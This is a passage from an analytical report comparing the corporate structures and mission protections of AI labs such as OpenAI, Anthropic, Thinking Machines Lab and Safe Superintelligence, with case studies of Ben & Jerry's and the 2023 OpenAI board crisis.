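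Seven companies, among them Google, Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA, agreed to buy a further $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the offering. Amazon's Class N holding was due to be 14.6% of the company. None of them gets a general vote, but several also sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity. Bercea puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at about $900 billion, including up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI subsidiary. Revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October. Anthropic owes most of the committed money whether or not a model is ready to release, so its founders have to keep sales growing even though they cannot lose a stockholder vote.

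Anthropic's share classes don't protect it against a government either. In early 2026 the US Department of War suggested that it could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic lift its limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic listed the dispute among its risks to investors.

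## What structures have newly founded AI labs chosen?

The founders of a new lab can write its charter before anyone else has a vote, whereas Anthropic's founders spent five years adjusting theirs with investors and trustees. Two of the best-funded new labs were founded by people who were close to OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, both raised concerns about Sam Altman with the nonprofit's board. *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* (Rumage, 2026) recounts that both signed a petition for his return after the board dismissed him. Both had therefore seen a mission-bound board use its power to remove Altman and then fail to keep him out.

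Neither Mira Murati nor Ilya Sutskever is known to have given an outside body any power over the lab they founded after leaving OpenAI. Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, is reportedly a public benefit corporation in which she can outvote the rest of the board. The legal form of Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, is unconfirmed.

### Which labs count

This group consists of labs that were founded in 2024 or later, aim to train frontier models (models close to the most capable of their time), and attracted hundreds of millions of dollars within about two years. The date excludes xAI and Inflection AI, an earlier startup that was also a PBC.

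Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence meet all three conditions. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in its first five months. It released its first model of its own, Inkling, in July 2026, and Fortune (2026) quoted the company's admission that Inkling "is not the strongest model available today". But The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief’s Startup* reported in March 2026 that the company would deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest hardware from 2027. Nvidia's chief executive has put the cost of a gigawatt of data-center capacity at $50 billion to $60 billion. Safe Superintelligence qualifies because its stated purpose is to build only superintelligence.

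Six more labs probably qualify:

- Reflection AI, which two former Google DeepMind researchers started in 2024
- Periodic Labs, the least certain of the six, because it builds AI for physical science
- Humans&
- AMI Labs, the Paris company of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist
- Ineffable Intelligence, the London company of David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind
- Recursive Superintelligence

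The table marks these six structures as "unchecked" because company statements or registry filings may well show what they are. "Not established" means the available statements and press accounts leave the question open.

| | Thinking Machines Lab | Safe Superintelligence | The six other labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | February 2025 | June 2024 | 2024 or later |
| Legal form | PBC, according to press accounts | Not established | Unchecked |
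| Place of incorporation | Not established; offices in San Francisco | Not established; offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv | Unchecked |
| Who controls the board | Murati, on terms reported before the funding round closed | Not established | Unchecked |
| Mission clause in the charter | Wording not established | Not established | Unchecked |
| Mission in the founders' words | Adaptable AI, more capable AI and open science | Safe superintelligence, and no other product | Unchecked |
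| Basis for these entries | Company statements and press reports, not registry records | Founders' statements, press reports and a startup database, not registry records | None |

Of the eight labs on the list, one is reported to be a PBC, one's legal form is not established, and six are unchecked. None is confirmed to have a conventional structure, but because seven of the forms are unknown, this doesn't show that conventional structures are rare among new labs.

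In a June article on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, Fortune (2026) wrote that only three companies had ever installed a mission guardian able to override investors in a for-profit business. The descriptions fit Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. If that count is complete, none of the eight new labs had such a guardian by mid-2026. But a young private company could have an arrangement that scholars haven't noticed, so a search of the eight charters would be stronger evidence.

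### Why a name does not reveal the form

Delaware allows a PBC to put the label in its name but does not require it. Anthropic, PBC and OpenAI Group PBC both use it. A PBC that leaves it out must tell anyone to whom it privately issues stock that it is a PBC, but its customers may not find out. Thinking Machines Lab's *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* (2026) gives the company's name as "Thinking Machines Lab, Inc.", which could be the name of a PBC or a conventional corporation.

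The certificate of incorporation is more useful, because the heading of a Delaware PBC's certificate has to state that the company is one. Press accounts are a poor substitute. They described xAI as a benefit corporation for more than a year after it gave up that status, and most accounts of Thinking Machines date from its launch. Rumage still described Thinking Machines as a PBC in January 2026, which is some evidence of its status but not a registry record.

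A lab's office address doesn't show where it is incorporated, since many companies with offices in California incorporate in Delaware. Labs outside the United States fall under other registries and legal forms. If Ineffable Intelligence is a British company, its articles should be free to read online at Companies House, the national registry. A French company can write a social mission into its articles and register as a *société à mission*, a status that has existed since 2019 and that a search for "PBC" would miss.

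### Thinking Machines: the public benefit

Murati chose the PBC form to highlight a commitment to AI that is accessible and beneficial to the public, according to eWeek. At its launch, the company said it aimed to help people adapt AI systems to their own needs, lay the foundations for more capable systems, and foster open science. It also promised to publish papers and code regularly.

These aims come from founders' statements, and the public benefit in the charter may be worded differently. If the charter repeats them, the open science aim would be easier to check than xAI's clause was, because outsiders can see whether a company publishes its research. The second aim would hardly restrain any lab, since they all want more capable systems. None of the three aims includes holding back a dangerous model, although eWeek reports that Murati presented openness as a way to keep AI in line with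 human values and safety.

### Thinking Machines: the board vote

The structure was unusual because it gave Murati a board vote equal to the votes of all the other directors combined, plus one. The Information reported the terms in spring 2025 after seeing documents that the company had shared with potential investors. Murati was then close to raising $2 billion at a $10 billion valuation from a group led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz.

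On a board of five, Murati has five votes and the other four directors have one each, so she can outvote them even when they are unanimous. Enlarging the board doesn't change this, because her number of votes grows with it.

| Directors on the board | Votes of all the others | Murati's votes | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 60.0% |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 55.6% |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | 53.8% |
| 9 | 8 | 9 | 52.9% |

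Her share of the votes falls toward half as the board grows but never reaches it. If a decision required a two-thirds majority, or six of the nine votes, she would have to persuade one colleague. No such rule has been reported.

*The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) described this as more control than even founders with super-voting shares, such as Mark Zuckerberg, have. Zuckerberg's shares let him choose Meta's directors, but each director has one vote, so he would have to replace a hostile majority before he could reverse its decision. Murati would outvote her directors in the meeting itself, so they could not dismiss her as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

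Delaware law permits this if the certificate provides for it, and by default the extra votes also count in board committees. But if Murati had a personal interest in a decision, such as her own pay, the company would get the best legal protection by having disinterested directors approve it, and her extra votes would not help with that. Garfinkle notes that she can also choose not to vote.

Nobody has published the final terms. Thinking Machines declined to comment to Garfinkle, and the round closed some weeks later at $12 billion rather than $10 billion, so other terms may also have changed. In January 2026, Rumage described the board vote as fact but did not say whether he had a source beyond the original report.

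### Thinking Machines: the share votes

The Information also reported, according to Garfinkle, that the founding team would have shares carrying 100 times the ordinary vote. If all other shares carried one vote each, the founders would hold a majority of stockholder votes with just under 1% of the stock, and about 92% of the votes with 10% of the stock. With ten-vote shares, like those Musk holds in SpaceX, they would need just over 9% of the stock for a majority.

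These shares belong to the founding team as a group, so they don't protect Murati the way her board vote does. If, hypothetically, she owned 15 of every 100 shares, the other founders 25 and everyone else 60, she would have 1,500 votes, the other founders 2,500 and everyone else 60. Her co-founders could then outvote her in electing directors, and she can use her board vote only if she has a seat. A stockholder agreement may guarantee her seat, as such agreements often do for a chief executive, but none is public.

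The question matters in practice because founders have left. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. If their shares kept 100 votes each, employees of competitors could have a large say in who sits on the board. Many companies convert such shares to ordinary ones when a founder leaves, but it is not known whether Thinking Machines does.

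### What this does to the public-benefit duty

If Thinking Machines is a Delaware PBC, all five directors in this example have a duty to balance profit against the public benefit, but only one decides the outcome. The other four can ask for information, argue, record their dissent or resign.

They would also find it hard to go to court, because a director has no separate right to sue over the balancing duty. A stockholder needs a 2% stake to sue, which was worth $240 million at the $12 billion valuation. The large investors and the founders are the most likely to hold that much.

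A court would then hold Murati to a lenient standard, because a disinterested director can easily meet the duty. Under Delaware law, owning stock in a PBC does not by itself make a director conflicted when balancing profit against the public benefit. A founder with billions of dollars at stake can therefore decide how much profit to give up for the public. Anthropic's Trust is based on the opposite assumption, that a financial stake does create a conflict.

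The arrangement could also help the mission. If Murati wanted to delay a model for safety reasons and the four other directors wanted to release it for the sake of their investors' returns, they would outvote her on an ordinary board. At Thinking Machines her vote would prevail, and the PBC form would give her a legal defense if the investors complained. She has already turned down an offer from Meta to buy the company. The public benefit at Thinking Machines is about as secure as Murati's commitment to it, and nobody inside the company can make up for it if that commitment weakens.

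In June 2026, reflecting on her time at OpenAI, Murati said that "the structure of governance in decision-making should not hinge on one person" and called for checks and balances, according to Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup's A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026). The remedy she described for her own lab was sharing knowledge and tools with as many people as possible. Outsiders may use these to find faults in the company's models, but sharing them gives nobody a vote in the company's decisions. If she still holds the board vote described in 2025, decisions at Thinking Machines depend on one person more than decisions at OpenAI ever did.

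### Nvidia's influence without votes

Formal control may matter less than it appears to. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), Gad Weiss, a fellow at New York University's law school, argues that investors and suppliers can pressure a startup's outside guardians by controlling the money, computing power or knowledge the startup needs. The argument applies equally to a founder with five votes out of nine.

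In September 2026, Thinking Machines was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026), which cited The Information. An earlier report in The Information, *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*, put the valuation at $40 billion or more before the new money. On those figures, Nvidia would get roughly 6% of the shares for its new investment, and it would have almost no say in stockholder votes because other shares carry 100 votes each.

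Nvidia would still supply the gigawatt of hardware on which the company's plans depend. At the price Nvidia's chief executive has quoted, that capacity would cost about ten times as much as the funding round raised. Murati could outvote her entire board and still be unable to train a frontier model if Nvidia delayed a delivery or declined to invest again. There is no evidence that Nvidia has used this position to influence a decision about safety, and it has its own reasons to want the company to succeed.

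### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence has made a stronger promise about safety than Thinking Machines, and much less is known about its structure. Sutskever announced it in June 2024 with the investor Daniel Gross and the researcher Daniel Levy. The founders said that the company would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its team, investors and business model were aligned with that goal. They argued that short-term commercial pressure would not affect its safety work because it would sell nothing in the meantime.

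Safe Superintelligence is almost certainly a for-profit company, since Fortune (2024) called it a "commercial enterprise" and outside investors have bought stakes in it, but it could be a PBC or a conventional corporation. The founders called it an American company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Startupim's *Safe Superintelligence* (2024), an entry in a database of Israeli startups, lists an Israeli registration number, 517028544. These are consistent if the number belongs to a local subsidiary. The entry doesn't list a legal form, and it is not an official registry record.

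It is also unclear who elects the directors. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*, reported that the company was raising more than $1 billion at a valuation above $30 billion. At that valuation, $1 billion buys about 3% of the company, so the founders could have raised large sums and kept most of the votes. Gross left for Meta in 2025 and Sutskever became chief executive, which probably concentrated control further.

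Unless it is in the charter, the safety mission is a statement of intent that the board can revise at any time. The business model is a more substantial commitment, because a company with no customers has no sales to protect or product deadlines to meet. But the founders could change that plan too, and a lab without revenue depends entirely on investors, who will eventually expect a return. OpenAI also began with no products and later created a for-profit arm to fund its research.

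If Sutskever has firm control of Safe Superintelligence, the company would make much the same decisions under a conventional charter as under a PBC charter. Learning which one it has would therefore matter less than learning that the charter forbids some action, such as releasing a model before an outside evaluation, or that someone other than the founders and investors has a vote.

### Why founders and investors choose simple structures

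Most public reasoning about simple structures comes from investors and legal scholars. Weiss explains that startups usually organize as Delaware corporations because of taxes, investors' expectations and lower transaction costs. Venture funds know the standard documents, and their lawyers can review them quickly. These are good reasons to avoid OpenAI's old capped-profit structure but weak reasons to avoid the PBC form, because a PBC is a Delaware corporation and can use nearly all the same documents.

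Weiss's stronger arguments are about outside control. Founders and investors normally share control of a startup, which helps people with different skills and appetites for risk trust one another. Giving outsiders part of that control disrupts this arrangement and may drive away the capital and staff that responsible development needs. The outsiders may also judge badly. A company can make an unsafe choice because its managers care too much about money or because they fail to see the danger. Guardians with no financial stake help with the first problem, but they usually know less than the founders and may be worse at spotting danger.

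He also thinks conventional corporations leave more room for a mission than critics suppose, because courts usually defer to directors, including on safety spending. Silicon Valley investors rarely sue founders in any case, because a reputation for suing would lose them future deals. This would explain why a founder who cares about safety might not bother with a special corporate form. The argument is less convincing in the hardest cases, where safety permanently costs stockholders money and the directors cannot honestly claim otherwise.

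Weiss's claim that unusual structures deter capital is harder to accept for the largest labs. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two most elaborate structures in the industry and raised more than almost anyone. But his claim is about most AI startups, and investors might be less tolerant of an unusual structure at a lab without a famous team. OpenAI also eventually gave up its profit caps, and Anthropic phased in its Trust over several years.

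Investors gave Garfinkle their reasons for accepting founder control, which is a separate choice from legal form. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures had seen a board vote like Murati's only once in 25 years, shortly before hers became public. He said it solves a real problem. Investors gain board seats with each funding round, and their directors can eventually outnumber the founders. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures said investors might agree to it because they could expect to get their money back even if the company failed, since a large technology firm would probably pay one or two billion dollars to hire the team. If the company succeeded, they would own part of the next Google.

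Butler's worst case for the investors would be even worse for the mission. Inflection AI was a PBC that promised to improve "human well-being and productivity". In 2024 Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff, which left the corporation with few people to pursue that public benefit. This did not require a stockholder vote to change the mission. Investors who count on a sale of that kind as their fallback have little reason to ask for a mission clause that would make it harder.

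Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that a founder who can win every vote "invalidates the core function of the board", including on when to sell the company, and he expected few investors to agree to such terms. Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings thought that provisions like this sometimes only formalize the control a founder already has. He placed Murati's deal at one end of a wide spectrum without calling it wrong. Garfinkle added that founders have to earn these terms again, because if a company performs poorly, its next investors will ask for a more ordinary board.

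### The case for adopting mission terms early

*AI Governance*, by the venture fund Variant, recommends the opposite. It advises founders to write mission terms into the charter at incorporation, because control is easiest to give up then. Each later round adds investors who have paid for a say in the company and will not want to lose it.

Variant argues that the PBC form alone is too weak for the purpose, partly because most companies name a benefit so vague that no fact could show they had failed to deliver it. A lab could instead commit to something a court can check, such as deploying frontier models only after a named safety evaluation. Variant also recommends giving a mission body the power to block specific actions, since a board can ignore a body that it only has to consult. The body's members need protection from removal too. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, an independent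 board kept authority over the ice-cream maker's social mission. In late 2025 the business became part of a new company, Magnum, which decided that the independent directors no longer qualified and removed them.

Variant ranks the options by how much they cost a company that needs money:

- **A higher vote to change the mission.** This costs almost nothing in a negotiation, because investors already use such clauses to protect their own terms. Few companies bother. Variant cites a 2024 study by the legal scholar Jens Dammann, who found that only four of the nineteen PBCs listed on US markets required a heightened vote to weaken their mission. Thirteen of the other fifteen protected different parts of their charters that way.
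- **A mission body with a veto and its own class of stock.** Investors accept a veto over a defined list of actions more readily than an open-ended one.
- **Voting control by a foundation with little of the equity.** The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the Danish drug maker's equity and 77% of its votes. Companies owned by foundations are about as profitable as comparable firms, and they last longer.
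- **A purpose trust that takes the company off the market for good.** The clothing company Patagonia did this, but its founder had never taken outside money.

Variant admits that each of these options can make a company harder to finance, and that a lab raising billions could not adopt the strongest ones on its first day. The admission is credible because Variant is a fund that makes such investments. It proposes adopting the first option immediately and scheduling the others to take effect at fixed points, such as a later funding round, a capability threshold or a stock-market listing. Anthropic's Trust followed a similar schedule from 2023. Variant borrows the idea from cryptocurrency projects, which promised to hand control to their users in stages. It concedes that many of those projects remained controlled by a few large holders, so the later stages have to be in writing and hard to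 reverse.

Variant's claims about individual labs need some care. It says that Anthropic has never published the vote needed to override the Trust, but this overlooks the company's certificate. Its survey also omits Thinking Machines, so the absence of Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, from its list of PBCs does not show that the company is a conventional corporation.

The reported terms at Thinking Machines weaken the argument that new labs cannot get investors to accept mission protections. Sands called the deal "a moment of extreme leverage" for Murati, and she used it to obtain a board vote of a kind he had hardly ever seen. Investors who would accept that would probably also have accepted a two-thirds vote requirement for changing the public benefit, which takes much less control from them. The charter's terms on that point are not public, so she may have asked for one as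 well.

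## How hard would it be to undo each company's mission commitment?

OpenAI's mission clause is the hardest to delete, because a nonprofit must consent and state attorneys general can challenge that consent in court. To delete theirs, Anthropic's founders would probably need the support of one director whom they and the Trust choose together. At Thinking Machines, Murati and her co-founders could probably delete the clause on their own, and xAI no longer has one. People can also get around a mission commitment without deleting it. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff without changing its charter, and owners and managers have done the same kind of thing elsewhere.

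The table compares these companies with a typical conventional lab, here a private Delaware corporation with venture investors. The Thinking Machines row is based on terms the press reported in 2025, assuming the company is a Delaware PBC. "By default" marks a legal rule that applies unless the charter sets a stricter one.

| | Who elects and removes directors | Who can delete the mission clause | Who can sue over the mission | What the company must publish |
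|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | The Foundation elects all and can remove any; other stockholders can remove up to a third in a year | The board and a stockholder majority by default, plus the Foundation's written consent | Holders of 2% of the stock; attorneys general, through the Foundation | A yearly report on the mission; the Foundation's tax filings |
| **Anthropic** | The Trust chooses three, and a fourth with a committee's consent; the founders' votes decide the other three | The board and a stockholder majority by default; a Trust veto is uncertain | Holders of 2% or $2 million of stock | Securities filings; a benefit statement to stockholders every two years |
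| **xAI, within SpaceX** | Musk | No clause left | Nobody | Securities filings, with no benefit report |
| **Thinking Machines** | Stockholders, with 100 votes a share for the founding team | Murati's vote on the board and the founders' votes as stockholders, by default | Holders of 2% of the stock | Nothing public; a benefit statement to stockholders every two years |
| **Conventional private lab** | Stockholders, often under an agreement between founders and investors | No clause | Nobody | Nothing about a mission |

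A small advantage of OpenAI's nonprofit parent is that it must file public tax documents with the Internal Revenue Service every year. Willison points out that a PBC has no equivalent duty.

### Who has to agree

Only OpenAI answers to enforcers who own no stock, the state attorneys general. Most of the investors who can sue at Anthropic and Thinking Machines would gain financially if the company gave its public benefit less weight. States have used the same power over charities elsewhere. The Hershey Trust, a charity that funds a school, controls about 81% of the votes at the chocolate maker. When the trust moved to sell the company in 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop the sale, according to Variant.

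An attorney general can also agree to loosen the terms. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the states to modify the 2025 agreement if the company's structure made a stock-market listing difficult (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

OpenAI has already removed words from its mission twice. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that in 2019 the nonprofit dropped its founding promise to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". During the recapitalization, OpenAI also removed the word "safely". Fried told Gioino that this second change did not matter much, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety and security. He is probably right about the near term, but the explicit promise of safety now depends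 more on agreements with two state offices, which can renegotiate them.

How hard it would be to undo Anthropic's commitment depends on whether its Trust can veto changes to the company's public benefit, which is disputed. According to the text of Fried and Reiter's paper, the Trust only has a right to notice of some major transactions, but one of the paper's tables lists such a veto. Both describe the charter before the listing. If the Trust has this veto now, Anthropic's clause is nearly as hard to delete as OpenAI's. If it doesn't, the founders need only a fourth director to propose the change, since they already hold enough stockholder votes to approve it. If Zvi is right that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust, they might also do that first.

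### Ways around the clause

A company can avoid a protective charter provision without amending it, for example by reincorporating in another state. The charter of The Trade Desk, an advertising-technology company, required a two-thirds vote for certain changes. In 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery let the company reincorporate in Nevada by a simple majority because the two-thirds provision didn't mention moving to another state. Variant cites the case to warn founders that a clause protecting a mission must cover mergers and reincorporation as well as amendments. The OpenAI Foundation's veto already covers mergers and sales.

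Safety policies are even easier to change, since companies usually keep them outside the charter. Anthropic used to pause work on a model that it could classify as dangerous. Fried and Reiter, citing The Wall Street Journal, note that in February 2026 the company said it would stop doing so if a competitor released a comparable or better model. Its public benefit clause stayed the same. OpenAI's safety framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though the Foundation's safety committee can still demand more than the framework does. If Anthropic's trustees dislike a change, they can only replace the directors who approved it.

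### The record of listed PBCs

Variant's survey of PBCs names no company that gave up the status after going public, but it was not designed to count departures, so there may have been some. The only AI developer it names as dropping a benefit label is xAI, which was private at the time.

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status may last because it constrains a listed company so little. Veeva, a software maker and the first public company to convert to a PBC, promises to make the industries it serves "more productive". Vital Farms, an egg producer, lists six public benefits, one of which is running a profitable business. United Therapeutics, a biotech company, promises patients "a brighter future" through new drugs. A lawyer who specializes in benefit corporations said that negotiations with shareholders had diluted this wording until it could describe almost any biotech company.

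No court has held a company to its stated public benefit in the fifteen years since Maryland passed the first benefit corporation law. By Variant's count, four listed Delaware PBCs have faced shareholder suits, and none of the suits concerned the duty to balance profit against the public benefit. Two studies from 2018 found that benefit corporations reported inconsistently and often ignored their duty to report.

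None of the companies in the three examples above promised to hold back a profitable product, so we can learn little from their experience about what happens when a public benefit becomes expensive. There is partial evidence of how investors react. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's PBC status could lead some investors to discount the stock. The price jumped at the first trade, which makes a large discount unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

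### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben & Jerry's is a harder test because its independent directors made a decision that its owner strongly opposed. When Unilever, a consumer-goods group, bought the company, it agreed to a board with eleven seats. Nine went to independent directors, who chose their own colleagues and successors, and Unilever filled the other two. The board was responsible for the social mission and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

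For two decades, Unilever and the directors settled their disputes in private. The directors say that in 2008 Unilever kept a Vermont factory open after they objected that closing it would devastate the local economy.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. The board objected to sales in territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Unilever opposed the decision, and the chief executive it had appointed added a line to the announcement saying the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors disowned that line to NBC.

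At least six American states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of the company's stock. Zinger, whose license the directors had tried to end, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him everything he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories, including ownership of the brand's Hebrew trademarks.

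They sued Unilever the next month, settled in December 2022 and sued again in November 2024. Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum then imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit, which disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned because they would not sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked the court for permission to challenge these changes. Magnum has reportedly said it will appoint a new independent chair, who will choose new directors.

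Variant concludes that the directors' veto "held strong" and that the arrangement failed because Magnum could remove the directors. The dates don't fit this account very well, because Unilever defeated the board on its most contested decision in 2022, three years before Magnum removed anyone. Even if the directors could not have been removed, Unilever would still have controlled the business and the money.

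### The argument that guardians can do too much

Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians can do too much as well as too little. Critics usually expect them to do too little, because their company needs investors, commercial partners and staff who own shares. But a company can tie its directors' pay to profit, while nobody knows how to measure a benefit to humanity well enough to pay for it. Investors also cannot remove guardians who choose their own successors. Without pay or the threat of removal to guide them, guardians may act on a mistaken idea of the mission.

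Guardians can harm investors and also set back the mission as they themselves understand it, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". The harm to the mission is essential to the argument because, on their account, guardians who cost investors money while advancing the mission would be doing their job.

Ben & Jerry's fits the definition fairly well, though the paper's evidence on the cost to Unilever is mixed. The paper reports that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, and Gioino reports a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever also published disappointing results that month, and the article that Fried and Reiter cite for the loss attributes it to rising commodity prices. They also mention the later resignation of Unilever's chief executive, but the headline they cite links it to a debacle involving the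 drug maker GSK and to the arrival of an activist investor. The lawsuits and divestments are easier to trace to the directors' decision. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

In the settlement and a later amendment, the directors also got Unilever to promise $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, and $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy Palestinian almonds or otherwise benefit the farmers who grow them. They later accused Unilever of breaking these promises.

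The paper's other example is the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, apparently in part because it thought he was commercializing products too quickly. When an executive protested that the directors could not have a duty to let the company die, one director answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". About 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. When Altman returned five days later, all but one of the remaining directors agreed to step down. Fried and Reiter conclude, partly because Sutskever and Murati later left, that the attempt to remove him may well have made OpenAI less safe.

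This case is weaker than the Ben & Jerry's one in some respects. The board said publicly that Altman had not been candid with it, and the paper concedes that safety may not have been the real reason. Sutskever and Murati had both signed the petition for his return, so it is hard to say how far the dismissal caused their departures. Investors' money was at serious risk for a few days, but OpenAI has since become worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The company had also warned them in writing to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

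OpenAI's directors gave way within five days because they had less power than their legal rights suggested. They could start a fight with Altman but could not keep the staff they needed to win it, much as the Ben & Jerry's board could end a license but not control the business behind it. Both boards had formal authority over a decision but little control over what others did next. This supports the paper's warning about backfiring, but it is weaker support for the idea that giving guardians less power would have served the mission better.

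### Are OpenAI's directors more constrained than in 2023?

Fried told Gioino that they are "not really constrained any more" than their predecessors were. After the recapitalization, the Foundation's directors still choose their own successors. The charter protects PBC directors from liability when they follow the mission-only rule on safety and security issues. The states define those issues to include every action and decision of the Foundation's safety committee, so the rule could apply to many AI projects.

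On other questions, the ordinary PBC balancing duty sets no minimum weight for profit. A board could weight profit at 20%, and the mission and the interests of people the company affects at 40% each.

Stockholders' right to remove directors does little to change this. Fried and Reiter read the charter as requiring the votes of two-thirds of the shares held outside the Foundation, or about 49% of all the stock, which is much easier to reach than two-thirds of all shares. But the Foundation can fill the empty seat with anyone it likes, so Fried and Reiter think the right "appears to have little bite".

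This reading of the law is persuasive, but the paper lists several reasons for caution that OpenAI's current directors have and their predecessors lacked or underestimated. The current directors saw what happened in 2023. Competitors have caught up, so holding back OpenAI alone would protect the public less. The Foundation's 26% stake also gives its directors more money to distribute if the company prospers. Fried and Reiter therefore doubt that a similar crisis will happen soon and think the current directors may well be tempted to put profit first. They worry about future directors, whom nobody can foresee, because the Ben & Jerry's arrangement also looked harmless for twenty years.

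Directors' legal freedom to ignore profit helps the mission if they care about safety. If they don't, only the attorneys general can do much about it, and Fried and Reiter suspect that the states may lack the will, the means or the political clout to act.

### The "kill switch"

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design because a supermajority of stockholders could override the Trust. They call this power a kill switch and welcome its deterrent effect on trustees, which worried Stein-Perlman. They doubt that investors would use it if humanity were really at risk, partly because the public and the government would object.

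That reassurance works only when everyone can see the danger. If the trustees consider a model dangerous and the investors consider it safe, the investors could remove the trustees in good faith and be wrong.

The paper dates from May 2026, before Anthropic's prospectus. If founders and employees can now override the Trust, buyers of Anthropic's stock no longer have the protection that Fried and Reiter recommended for them.

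Investors have also lost some informal leverage because Anthropic doesn't need another funding round right away. By Zvi's figures, it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, before it raised anything from the listing. However, its commitments to buy computing power are several times that amount.

### The case for trusts and foundations

Defenders of outside control argue that a mission is safest with people who cannot profit from abandoning it. Variant's main evidence is research by the economist Steen Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann on foundation-owned companies. These companies match comparable firms on profit and take less risk, so outside control evidently doesn't have to ruin a business. The Hershey Trust turned down a $12 billion offer from Wrigley in 2002, and Hershey's board rejected a $23 billion offer from Mondelez in 2016.

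Fried and Reiter reasonably reply that these foundations want what other investors want, a profitable company. The Hershey Trust needs the chocolate company's income to support its school, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation uses the drug maker's profits to fund medical research and other causes. Neither routinely has to choose between its purpose and a profitable product. A foundation whose purpose is to make AI safe might often have to, and the studies of Danish and other foundation-owned companies don't show how it would behave.

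OpenAI and Novo Nordisk differ less than the paper suggests. The OpenAI Foundation also pays for its charitable work from its stake in the business, and Variant criticizes OpenAI for this. Anthropic's trustees have no stake in the company, which is closer to Variant's ideal, but they have less power over it.

Defenders have a stronger argument when they cite companies without strong guardians. The founders of DeepMind, the AI lab that Google bought, got Google to promise an independent ethics board. According to Variant, the board met once before Google replaced it, and in 2023 Google merged the lab into its main AI group. At Meta, a majority of the outside shareholders voted in 2024 to give the lead independent director power over the board's agenda, but Zuckerberg's super-voting shares defeated the proposal. Fried and Reiter show that guardians sometimes fail. To show that a company is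 better off without guardians, they would also need to count the missions that failed because nobody had the power to object.

Fried and Reiter also make an argument that applies to every structure in the table. If only one or two labs have guardians, a rival can build whatever those labs decline to build, and the public gains little from their restraint. No single company's charter can solve this, because it cannot bind competitors, though a lab that holds back a dangerous model still avoids causing that harm itself and may have time to warn others. Fried and Reiter advise regulators not to count on most firms to adopt guardians voluntarily.

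## Did OpenAI's outcome cause the other companies' choices?

OpenAI's outcome mostly did not cause the other companies' choices. Before OpenAI's final terms became public in October 2025, xAI had dropped its benefit status, Anthropic had set up its Trust, and Murati had reportedly negotiated her decisive board vote. Of the companies compared here, only SpaceX and Anthropic are known to have rewritten their governance afterwards, and neither followed OpenAI's model. OpenAI's earlier history mattered more. Anthropic's founders designed their company after working at OpenAI, and the board crisis of November 2023 made investors and customers ask whether another lab could break down the same way.

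### What the dates allow

Other companies could respond only to what they knew about OpenAI when they chose their structures. OpenAI's capped-profit structure had been public since 2019, and Altman's dismissal and return were widely reported in November 2023. OpenAI's plan to convert to a for-profit PBC was public by early October 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI formally proposed ending the nonprofit's control, and it dropped the idea in May 2025. The detailed safety conditions became public only in October 2025, so no company could have copied or deliberately avoided them before then.

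| Choice | Date | Latest OpenAI event it could answer | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic becomes a PBC and plans the body that became the Trust | 2021 | The capped-profit structure | Influence, through the founders' time at OpenAI |
| xAI forms as a benefit corporation | March 2023 | The capped-profit structure | Cannot be decided |
| xAI drops the status | May 2024 | The board crisis | Cannot be decided |
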